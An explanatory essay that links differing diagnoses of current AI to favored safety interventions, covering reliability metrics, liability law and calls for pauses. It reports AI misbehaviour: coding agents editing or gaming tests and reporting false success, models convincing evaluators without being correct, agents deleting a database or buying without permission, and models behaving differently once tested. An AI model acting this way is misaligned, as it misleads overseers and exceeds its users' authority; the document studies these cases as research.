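# How beliefs about what current AI lacks shape which safety interventions people favor

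## What current AI is said to lack, and the remedies on offer

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm through accidents, misuse, or loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system. People who share that aim propose very different remedies, including engineering standards, making companies pay for the damage their products do, designing machines to be uncertain about what their users want and therefore ask, and having governments limit the computing power used for new systems.

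These demands reflect different diagnoses, or claims about what current AI systems lack or what is wrong with them. An intervention is a technical, legal or political measure meant to make AI safer. A diagnosis alone rarely leads someone to favor a particular intervention. Two people can agree that a system fails at random, yet one asks for better testing and the other for lawsuits because they disagree about whether courts work.

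### How a language model becomes an agent

Much of the dispute concerns large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar products. A language model estimates how likely a sequence of words is. For example, *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, which the Berkeley computer scientist submitted to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, notes that "happy birthday" is far more common than "happy under".

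The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts, describes how developers train these models in stages. In pre-training, they feed a neural network an enormous amount of text. At each point, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, word fragment). An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. In symbols, the procedure lowers the average of −log p(next word | preceding words). The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it is not yet much use as an assistant because it may follow a question with more questions.

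In post-training, developers first train the model on sample conversations in which questions get polite and helpful answers. Then they apply reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score can be based on people's rankings of several answers to the same question, from which the system learns to score new answers. It can also come from a program, which for a coding task runs the model's code against a set of tests and rewards a pass. Since the start of 2025, gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models work longer on each problem, and less from size alone.

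Developers turn a model into an agent by adding software called scaffolding. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the model outputs an action, such as a command to open a file. The scaffolding carries out the command and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. The model and scaffolding repeat this cycle, often for many steps. A reader may catch a chatbot's wrong sentence, but people have fewer chances to step in when an agent mistakenly deletes a file or sends a payment.

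By the end of training, several signals have shaped the network: which word came next, which answer people ranked highest, and whether the code passed its tests. Each is an imperfect proxy for what a user wants. People disagree about what sort of system training produces.

### Pattern-matchers and optimizers

Some people see current AI as an unreliable pattern-matcher that reproduces regularities in its training data and fails unpredictably outside them. They point to invented citations, contradictory answers to simple questions, and superhuman game programs with odd blind spots. Russell's research group showed that an average human player could beat a Go program rated more than 1,000 points above the best human by playing in an unusual but legal style that would not trouble a human opponent. On this view, AI lacks reliability, the ability to do its task correctly and consistently across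 repetitions, changed conditions and long sequences of steps. Some critics add that it lacks a world model, an internal representation of how things work that a system can use to predict the results of actions.

On another view, current AI is a capable optimizer, meaning it is good at finding actions that achieve an objective, whether or not the objective is the right one. The fault is then a misspecified objective, meaning the goal a machine was given or learned differs from what people want. Russell calls this the King Midas problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

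The two views lead to different expectations about how greater capability affects safety. If the problem is unreliability, a more capable system will often be safer because it can handle more of the situations it encounters. But if the system has the wrong objective, added capability makes that objective more dangerous.

In a variant of the optimizer diagnosis, the problem is that nobody knows what objectives training has produced. Russell said of large language models in *AI Regulation*, his spoken statement at the same 2023 hearing, that "we don't even know what their objectives are". People write to persuade, to sell and to court romantic partners, and a network that learns to imitate their writing may pick up such goals too. Engineers can try to correct an objective they know is wrong, but they have no good way to tell whether the correction worked if they cannot read the objective.

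These diagnoses can overlap. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. This could accurately be called either a breakdown under unfamiliar conditions or the competent pursuit of a wrong goal.

### Four families of intervention

Reliability engineering aims to make a system do its task correctly and consistently, and to measure how often it fails. In retrieval-augmented generation, for example, software finds relevant documents in a database and gives them to the model before it answers, so that the answer can rest on a source instead of on recall. Such methods reduce failure rates, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no combination of them yet ensures the reliability that critical uses require.

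Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one's product or conduct has caused. It compensates the injured and gives developers a financial reason to prevent injuries without a regulator having to prescribe how. In 2023 an American radio host sued OpenAI for defamation after its chatbot, ChatGPT, generated a false claim that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025.

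Objective uncertainty is a design in which a machine treats its objective as unknown and learns it from people. The aim is to avoid a fixed goal that could turn out to be wrong. The main example is the assistance game, a mathematical model in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences but must infer them from what the person says and does. Russell, who advocates the approach, wrote in his 2023 testimony that it was far from ready to be a required template for deployed systems.

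Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. Compute controls are rules that limit, license or monitor AI development through chips, data centers or the size of training runs. They appeal to people who doubt that anyone can police software, since anyone can copy a program but only a few manufacturers make the most advanced chips, in plants that cost tens of billions of dollars. Russell proposed to the Senate one such measure, hardware that runs only programs an authorized producer has signed cryptographically.

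### A coding agent that edits the tests

Programmers check their code with tests, which run a function on a known input and compare the output with the right answer. Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to make all the tests pass, and one keeps failing. The agent changes the expected answer in the test file to whatever its own code returns, reruns the tests, which now all pass, and reports success even though the software is still broken.

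*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) deliberately provokes this behavior. It takes coding tasks with written specifications and alters the tests to contradict them. In one task, a function that should return 2 must return 3 to pass. An agent can therefore pass only by violating the specification, which counts as cheating. The instructions prohibited changing the tests. GPT-5, the strongest model in the experiment, cheated 76% of the time on one set of realistic tasks with many files.

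Newer models still have this problem. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) made acceptance depend on passing the visible tests, and 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Rates varied by model from 0.8% to 62.8% of runs in December 2026, according to the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of its safety tests.

Someone with the pattern-matcher diagnosis thinks the agent has misfired: it has learned that good work tends to end with passing tests, and in an unusual case it produces the passing tests without doing the work. Such acts can have innocent causes. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports six runs in which Google's Gemini deleted the test script after solving the problem correctly, and attributes this to Gemini's training in clearing away its own test files. *Cheating behaviour in frontier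 model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute's analysis of cybersecurity tests, found that models often described a forbidden action as allowed, possibly because they genuinely misunderstood. This diagnosis suggests ordinary remedies: locking the test file, checking the code against further tests that the agent never saw, and letting the customer sue if the product still ships broken software.

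Zhong and colleagues tried some of these remedies. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the agents also did worse on the unaltered tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them but not from cheating in other ways, such as writing code that recognizes a test's input and returns the expected answer for that input alone.

Someone with the optimizer diagnosis would expect those other tricks. On this reading, the agent did its job well, because training and instructions had defined the job as passing all the tests, and editing the file was an easy way to do that. If developers block that method, the agent finds another. Some of the OpenAI models' solutions returned an object built to compare as equal to anything, which takes more skill than changing a number in a file.

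A remedy then has to change the objective, and the obvious first step is to reword the request. On a set of simpler tasks, GPT-5 cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt asked it to meet the specification and pass all the tests. It still did so when the prompt left out the part about passing. The objective therefore can't have come only from the request, and presumably training supplied the rest. The rate fell to 1% when the prompt told the model to stop and explain any flawed test.

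Advocates of objective uncertainty would want an agent to treat the contradiction as a sign that it may have misunderstood the developer, and to ask. The experiment included a crude stand-in, an option to flag the task for a human and quit. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on another set of tasks dropped from 54% to 9%, while the rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. The result gives some reason to think that deference is worth building in, although having an option to ask is not the same as being uncertain about the goal.

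Both kinds of failure appear in *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of 30 large programming tasks. Some programs have features that work individually but not together, which looks like poor engineering. Others are just lookup tables that reproduce the answers to the visible tests.

Someone who thinks nobody knows the model's objectives can conclude very little from the edited file. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, note that a model can skip hard tests out of a narrow habit, with no reasoning about reward, or because it generally does whatever it believes its grader rewards. To tell these apart, they trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader favored a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user, favored the opposite. In the other copy's documents, these preferences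 were reversed. The difference in how often the two copies used the style measures how far the model follows the grader. This difference grew across successive snapshots of one OpenAI training run without safety training.

Checks like this are new, and until they are reliable, someone who accepts this diagnosis has a reason to restrict the training of more powerful systems, because locking a file or improving a prompt would not reveal what other goals a system pursues.

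### From diagnosis to intervention

None of these readings amounts to a policy yet. A person who thinks the agent misfired could ask for a locked file, a right to sue, a licensing agency, or nothing at all. What takes that person the rest of the way is a connecting premise, a further assumption needed to get from a diagnosis to an intervention. An argument for liability might run like this:

1. Coding agents fail unpredictably on unfamiliar tasks (the diagnosis).
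2. They will go on doing so for years.
3. The first people they harm will be customers, who can show what they lost.
4. Money can make good the loss.
5. Courts will assign the loss to the company responsible.
6. So the law should make developers liable (the intervention).

If the agent controls hospital equipment instead, money cannot undo the harm, and the same diagnosis supports requiring proof of safety before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the difficulty of establishing which of several agents working together caused the damage. When nobody can do so, oversight by a regulator may seem better than relying on lawsuits. If the harm would affect everyone at once, as in the worst loss-of-control scenarios, a lawsuit may not be possible afterward.

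Trust also affects which remedies people favor. People can settle for voluntary standards if they expect companies to act on their own test results. Otherwise they will want a court or an agency to enforce the standards, and they have to trust that institution too.

The case for an intervention also depends on how soon the gap will close. A rule written around a missing ability becomes pointless if AI gains that ability next year, while a fear of capable optimizers becomes more urgent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may choose useless or harmful measures, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed. It traces disagreement about loss of control to differing views of what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and how people will deploy them. Of these, only the views about behavior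 are close to a diagnosis, and the others are connecting premises.

Experts disagree about such premises. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with training or experience in AI. In the survey, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that surpasses the best human scientists at research, was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly. Only about one in ten of those invited replied, so the percentages are rough.

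The diagnoses are also compatible. A system can be erratic at one task and very effective at pursuing the wrong goal in another, and some people think current AI has both faults. Russell's 2023 testimony raised worries about objectives and also listed abilities that language models lacked, including a consistent world model and planning over long periods. Parts of his account are now out of date. He wrote that models could not deliberate at length before answering and had no memory beyond their current text, but developers have since built reasoning models that can deliberate this way and agents that have such memory.

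Russell thought the missing abilities could arrive with little warning, so he did not treat their absence as a reason to relax. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford gave a speech dismissing atomic energy as "moonshine", and the next morning Leo Szilard read about it and conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Russell concluded that nobody should stake the future on AI continuing to lack a particular ability. His recommendations therefore included taking defamatory systems off the market, research on assistance games, and registering hardware and possibly large training runs.

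## Unreliable systems: testing, engineering standards and release only after proof of safety

The idea that AI is dangerous because it often doesn't work is older than ChatGPT. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues argued that debates about AI ethics and regulation tend to assume that products do what their sellers claim, when many don't. Some attempt impossible tasks, such as telling from a photograph of someone's face whether they are a criminal. Others have design faults, fail after release because conditions differ from those in testing, or never had the advertised abilities. On this view, people should ask whether a system works before they ask whether it is fair or has the right values.

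The American health-records company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, attributes this partly to the training data, which included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The tool had therefore learned partly from the diagnosis it was supposed to make.

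Faults do more damage the more people use a product. Suppose a hundred million people each send a chatbot ten requests a day, and it makes a dangerous mistake once in a million requests. It would make a thousand dangerous mistakes a day, yet a developer who tested ten thousand requests before release would have had a 99% chance of seeing none.

Unreliability is more dangerous in agents because their mistakes are actions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several recent cases, including Replit's coding assistant deleting a live database despite instructions forbidding it and OpenAI's Operator agent buying something without the user's confirmation. The argument from unreliability therefore rests only on the observations that current systems fail in ways people don't foresee and that people keep giving them more to do. It doesn't need a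 theory of what machines want or a forecast about future systems.

### From a license to a pause

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, is one of the best-known advocates of this view. When he testified to the Senate on May 16, 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked him for specific rules, and he proposed three (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). The first was a safety review, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conducts for medicines, before a company releases a system to 100 million people. The second was an agency to monitor products after release, with the power to recall them. The third was government funding for research on AI that can reason about what it is doing, rather than only on bigger models.

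He explained the third request to another senator, Mazie Hirono. He said nobody knows how to build a system that understands harm in general, so developers collect examples that people have labeled as harmful, and the system checks whether a new case resembles them. It can therefore miss a danger unlike any of the examples.

Marcus (2023), in *Replies to Senate Queries*, filled in the details that June. He compared large-scale release to clinical trials. A company would have to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Outside experts would examine it and could demand more data or further safeguards. Small research projects would only have to register. Audits would continue after release, and licenses and watermarks would make it possible to trace harm to a company, which matters for lawsuits. He also described a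 chatbot, available to millions of children, that told a user who claimed to be a 13-year-old girl how to deceive her parents about going away with a 31-year-old man. He saw no way to fully prevent such responses with the technology of the time, and suggested considering age limits.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sat beside Marcus at the hearing and also supported licensing. Marcus was worried about what AI couldn't do, but Altman told Hirono that the models of 2023 didn't need a licensing scheme and that he wanted one for the far more powerful systems he expected soon.

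By September 2026 Marcus wanted more than a license, and *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) asks for a pause in building, or at least deploying, AI that people cannot trust, and for an end to giving it internet access. He thinks human extinction is unlikely but catastrophe is a real risk, and he insists that the problem is that the machines are "too unreliable", not too smart. The pause would last until developers could ensure reliability and trustworthiness, either by fixing language models or by starting again with deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. If governments won't impose a pause, he leans towards a public boycott as a last resort.

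Marcus's diagnosis hardly changed in those three years, but the premises connecting it to the interventions he favored did. In 2023 he had been optimistic about the Senate, which then put nothing substantial to a vote. The systems he had long compared to bulls in a china shop had gained access to the internet. People inside the industry were saying openly that they had no solution. Marcus quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger's diagnosis is different, because he fears systems that are too capable, but the lack of a plan is enough for Marcus's argument.

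### Measuring reliability

A pause that lasts until systems are reliable needs some way to tell when they are. Rabanser and colleagues, a Princeton group that includes Kapoor and Narayanan, took their measures from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill. They divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve metrics in all:

- Consistency is whether an agent that repeats a task gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost.
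- Robustness is how much of its accuracy the agent keeps when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user rephrases the request.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, and whether it is more confident about its successes than about its failures.
- Safety, in a narrow sense, is how rarely the agent breaks its rules and how little damage it does when it breaks them.

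To score consistency of results, the researchers run each task several times, find the fraction of runs that succeed, *p*, and compute (2*p* − 1)². With five runs, an agent that succeeds every time scores 1, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. An agent that fails every time also scores 1. The researchers intend this, because they measure accuracy separately, and a company can work around a task its agent always gets wrong more easily than one it gets wrong at random.

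The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. The researchers leave it out of the overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average score.

They used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 open-ended tasks that require browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26. Each agent attempted each task five times. The team also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and asked the agents to rate their confidence afterwards.

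Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents often failed to repeat a success. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to solve a problem. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but some did worse when a user rephrased a request. Safety improved more clearly. The newest models broke fewer rules, and their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

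Two of OpenAI's models show how uneven the progress is. The airline-task scores below come from Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and its companion page for GPT-5.2.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Consistency of results | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Match between confidence and success | 0.728 | 0.890 |
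| Telling successes from failures | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Share of tasks without a violation | 94.9% | 93.6% |

Accuracy rose by 19 percentage points, while consistency of results barely moved. An agent would have a consistency score of about 0.83 if it got the same result in all five runs on roughly three quarters of the tasks and split four to one on the rest, which is a lot of variation for software that handles refunds.

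However, the overall shortfall from perfect reliability fell from 0.19 to 0.11 between the two models, a large improvement. Rabanser and colleagues describe reliability as an industry-wide plateau, which seems fair for GAIA but too strong for structured tasks like these. The evidence is also thin. The airline benchmark has only 26 tasks, the team used a single scaffold for each benchmark, and a language model judged the violations. The tests don't cover newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. They show that accuracy and reliability can diverge, but they can't show how long the gap will last, and the case for a long pause depends partly on that.

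### A hundred steps in a row

Small error rates matter more as tasks get longer. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, the errors are independent, and one error ruins the task. The chance of success is then *p*ⁿ. With 99% success per step, the agent has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task and a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task.

To finish 99% of 100-step tasks, an agent needs a per-step success rate of 0.99^(1/100), or about 99.99%, which is one error in ten thousand steps instead of one in a hundred. Even an increase from 99% to 99.9%, which would hardly show on a test of single steps, raises success on the whole task from 37% to 90%.

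Real errors are rarely independent. They cluster because some tasks are hard throughout and others are easy. Suppose that nine tasks in ten have an error rate of 0.1% per step and the tenth has 9.1%. The average is still 1%, but the agent now completes about 81% of its tasks, including about 90% of the easy ones and almost none of the hard ones. In the extreme case, where the steps of a task either all go wrong or all go right, it completes 99%.

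When failures cluster, the simple formula therefore underestimates how many tasks succeed. But clustering also means that thousands of companies using the same model may all fail on the same unusual case on the same day, and trying again won't help any of them.

The calculation also changes if the agent can correct its errors. If it notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten before they spread, a 1% error rate becomes 0.1%, and success over 100 steps rises to 90%. If it repairs 99 in 100, success rises to 99%. Starting over can also work if something can recognize a successful attempt and the failed ones do no lasting harm. An agent with a 37% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 99% of the time.

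Those conditions are hard to meet. Rabanser and colleagues want researchers to distinguish transient errors, which a retry can fix, from persistent ones that reflect a blind spot. But a retry can't undo some actions, such as deleting a database that has no backup. The agent's own judgment is a weak check. On the airline tasks, given one success and one failure, GPT-5.5 was more confident about the success only 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Automated tests are a better check unless the agent tampers with them, as many did in *ImpossibleBench*.

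### What a proof of safety would have to show

The resulting engineering program resembles practice in older industries. Rabanser and colleagues want developers to run every test many times, vary the wording and the environment, and test again after release, because databases and tools keep changing. A company could require minimum scores before an agent leaves closed testing, and it would report and investigate incidents. Agents with more autonomy would have to meet higher standards. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant for someone who checks its work, but it shouldn't work unsupervised. Princeton University researchers have also urged the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, to measure reliability as well as accuracy.

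Test scores alone fall well short of proof, though. If a system's true failure rate is *f*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so a tester needs about 3/*f* tests with no failures to be 95% confident that the rate is below *f*. Showing a failure rate below one in ten thousand takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. Even with no failures, the airline benchmark, with 26 tasks and five runs each, could only show a rate below about 2%. US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Confirming that through test flights alone would take about three billion hours without such an error, which is impossible in practice.

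Aviation engineers therefore rely on analysis as well as testing. They specify the conditions a system will face, work out how each part can fail and what would follow, and add backups. A safety case combines this analysis with test results. Language models make such analysis difficult because engineers can't tell from inspecting the network how it will behave. In 2023, Marcus likewise called the systems opaque and hard to predict.

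In engineering, reliability usually means the probability that a system does its job without failure for a set period under set conditions. Rabanser and colleagues concede that no part of this definition has a clear meaning yet for a general-purpose agent. An agent may get the right result by unsafe means, so it is unclear even what counts as a failure. Nobody can list all the requests and websites it will encounter, and its surroundings change constantly. The comparison with medicines has the same weakness, because the FDA approves a fixed substance for particular medical conditions, while people use a chatbot for anything they like.

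Proving safety is much easier when the use is narrow. A company might well be able to make a safety case for an agent that handles airline refunds up to $500 and passes anything larger to a supervisor, but it is hard to see how anyone could make one for a chatbot that answers whatever people type. Marcus's 2023 test required only that benefits outweigh harms, which is a weaker standard than proof of safety, since regulators approve drugs with known side effects. But if examiners had insisted on good evidence about every likely use, his licensing scheme would have kept general chatbots off the market. In that respect, the pause he asked for in 2026 is closer to his 2023 proposal than it seems.

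### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with much of this diagnosis. Their 2025 essay describes a "capability-reliability gap" that has held back useful agents. Yet they oppose requiring licenses to build or distribute powerful models, and they expect less danger than Marcus does from systems that don't work well.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI resembles electricity or the internet in that it may transform society, but over decades and under human control. This takes decades because a new method has to become a product, and then organizations have to change how they work to use it. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electric power, because owners first had to redesign them around production lines. Adoption is even slower in fields where mistakes can do serious harm. Institutions that predict crime or insurance risk, for instance, mostly use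 decades-old statistical techniques. If this is right, the damage from unreliable AI will be limited, because people won't trust an erratic system with anything important.

Narayanan and Kapoor think harm arises mainly when people deploy AI, so they want rules for each sector and use. Their example is self-driving cars. Cruise expanded aggressively, had a worse safety record than its more cautious rival Waymo, lost its license and fell behind. Regulators didn't need to control who could build the underlying models.

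For catastrophic risks they recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from shocks. Their measures include early warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and help for software developers who use AI to find flaws before attackers do. They also favor openly available models and several competing regulators, though they admit that both could make a superintelligent system harder to control, if anyone ever builds one.

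They object to restriction mainly because they think it won't last. The knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread, and training keeps getting cheaper, so a government would need ever harsher measures to enforce the restriction. Restriction also leaves most products dependent on a few companies' models, so a single flaw in one model can affect every product built on it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And they think a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on contested beliefs about future AI.

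Their follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), estimates that limits on release would delay dangerous abilities by only a matter of months, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only about that far behind the best closed ones. They consider it urgent to use that time to test the defenses of hospitals, schools and power grids, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA. They concede that governments have done little of this, because it requires cooperation from legislatures and many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company alone. Marcus has also given up on prompt action from Washington, but he thinks the public should boycott the products, rather than focusing, as they do, on repairing ordinary policymaking.

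Resilience covers the misuse of a system that works, which better reliability would not. Marcus's list of possible catastrophes includes AI-generated pathogens and attacks on critical infrastructure, and many such cases would involve this kind of misuse. A more reliable model could help the person misusing it more. It might also refuse harmful requests more reliably, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that refusals can prevent much misuse. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, and the model has no information about what happens to the email next. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defenses outside the model, such as in the filters that scan incoming mail.

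The disagreement with Marcus is largely about how quickly people give power to systems that haven't been shown to be reliable. The Replit and Operator cases, which Narayanan and Kapoor's own group cites, support Marcus's position, because companies gave those agents access to live databases and people's money before they were dependable. However, nobody had given them control of anything as dangerous as an aircraft. Organizations seem to be much more cautious where a regulator has to approve a product first, as with medical devices, than where a company can release a feature without approval. That supports extending pre-release checks to more uses, which is less than a general pause but more than waiting for organizations to be careful.

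### A reliable system with the wrong objective

People who see AI as a capable optimizer argue that reliability is the wrong thing to improve, because a consistent and robust system pursues a misspecified objective more effectively than one that keeps making mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues themselves warn that an agent could score well on their reliability measures while pursuing goals its user doesn't share, and that companies might treat a high score as permission to deploy.

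Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such a system would be caught long before anyone gave it serious responsibilities. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A consistent system may even be easier to catch, since a wrong goal that it pursues in every run will show up in testing.

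The reply works for crude misreadings of an instruction, but coding agents are evidence against its more general form. The *ImpossibleBench* and Gray Swan results show that developers have released models that cheat on tests, some of them very often, and customers keep using them. Organizations evidently tolerate some bad behavior if the product is useful enough.

The reply is weakest against a system that behaves well during tests and differently afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a model's internals, that AI also helps to detect deception, and that financial controls and other safeguards would limit the damage. That may all be true, but it requires tools for identifying a model's goals, which repeated runs and reworded prompts don't provide. Reliability engineering can therefore reduce one kind of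 danger without reducing the danger of deception. Marcus partly recognizes this, since his program has from the start included research on machines that can reason about human values.

### Harm from deterministic software

Marcus contrasts language models with older, deterministic AI. He writes that no search engine, recommendation engine or route planner has ever unexpectedly hacked a website or broken out of a closed test environment on its own. The claim is plausible but narrow, because older systems, such as Epic's sepsis tool, have caused other kinds of harm. Automated trading probably contributed to the flash crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged within minutes. Narayanan and Kapoor point to social media's recommendation algorithms, a type of system on Marcus's list. Many people blame these algorithms for serious social harm, although research on this remains contested.

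In Marcus's defense, route planners and recommendation engines can only do a few things. They can't write code or send messages, so their failures stay within limits that engineers can describe in advance. This is a good argument for restricting what a system may do, but it has little to do with determinism, because a language model that could only choose between three routes couldn't hack a website either.

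Determinism would also fix less than Marcus suggests. Rabanser and colleagues switched off deliberate randomness in every model that allowed it, but results still varied. They attribute this to details such as rounding and how busy the servers were. Engineers could remove those causes and make a language model give identical answers to identical prompts, but it could still give the same wrong answer every time or go wrong when a user rephrased the request.

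Deterministic software is at least easier to repair, because engineers can reproduce a failure, find its cause and check that the fix works. After the flash crash, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. These work whether or not anyone understands the trading programs. Similar limits, such as a cap on refunds or a rule that only a person can delete a database, could constrain an AI agent.

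## Liability: making developers pay for harm

Engineers know how to cap the refunds an AI agent can issue or stop it from deleting a database, but such limits cost money and make a product less convenient. Liability gives companies a reason to build them anyway, and the strength of that incentive depends on what an injured person must prove.

### Carelessness, defects and tigers

Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer's database. Under negligence, the customer has to show that the developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and that this caused the loss. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this standard of care as an inequality, under which skipping a precaution is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident it would prevent and *L* the loss. If a confirmation step would have cost $50,000 and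 removed a 1% chance of a $10 million loss, it would have prevented an expected loss of $100,000, so leaving it out was negligent.

Product liability concerns the product more than the maker's conduct. The customer must show a defect, which can be a flaw in one item, a bad design or a missing warning. Copies of a language model are identical, so complaints will mostly be about design and warnings. *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, a policy essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, points out that in some places the customer must also show that a safer design was economically feasible. This is hard to show when nobody can say which part of a neural network produced the error. A customer might instead point to a rival model that does the same job with fewer failures, and public comparisons like Gray Swan's make such evidence easier to find.

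Under strict liability in its fullest form, the developer pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. This applies only to abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and can cause great harm even when done carefully. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Lawyers also call much of product liability strict because the customer doesn't have to prove carelessness, but the customer still has to prove that the product was defective, which the fullest form doesn't require.

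All three standards require a maker, a victim and a traceable connection between them, so they suit people who see AI as unreliable software. To them, a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice is like a car with bad brakes. Strict liability also suits people who think nobody knows what objectives a model has learned, because the victim doesn't have to explain why the system acted as it did.

### Lawsuits instead of an agency

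At the May 2023 Senate hearing where Gary Marcus and Sam Altman called for licensing, the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley proposed lawsuits as a simpler option. He said agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they are supposed to regulate. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). He said Congress could create a federal right of action, which would let anyone harmed by AI go to court, alone or as part of a group. Altman thought people could already sue, but he agreed that clearer laws would be good.

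Marcus said no, because he thought the plan would make many lawyers wealthy but work too slowly, since litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley asked whether it would be slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways it would. Marcus also saw gaps in the law. He said courts know how to handle a single false statement but not billions of them from a foreign government, and that nobody was sure whether Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, covered chatbots. Hawley replied that Congress could easily settle that point, and that the threat of a $100 billion lawsuit is powerful in itself.

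In his written answers that June, Marcus asked for a new liability framework that would also hold companies responsible for indirect harm, such as when criminals use their tools to run large numbers of bots.

The argument returned in September 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside organizations and government websites. Anthropic and OpenAI were talking about slowing down, and David Sacks, an investor who chairs the President's science council and was the White House's AI adviser until March, told them to do so. But Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he objected to their requests for an antitrust exemption and an approval process that would supersede product liability in return. Sacks also thinks the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China and could lose that lead by creating what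 he called an "FDA for AI" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Marcus had asked for an agency like the FDA in 2023.

Kessler (2026), in *The Real AI Fear*, a *Wall Street Journal* column, argued that liability makes companies safer far more effectively than regulation does. He pointed to BMW and Mercedes, which received approval in Germany in 2024 for systems that let drivers take their eyes off the road. In 2026 both paused them in favor of systems that keep the driver in charge. The companies cited costs, but Kessler thinks the real reason was that courts would probably blame the carmaker for a crash that happened while the driver wasn't watching. He may be right, but those cars had needed a regulator's approval first, so the example shows liability working in addition to regulation.

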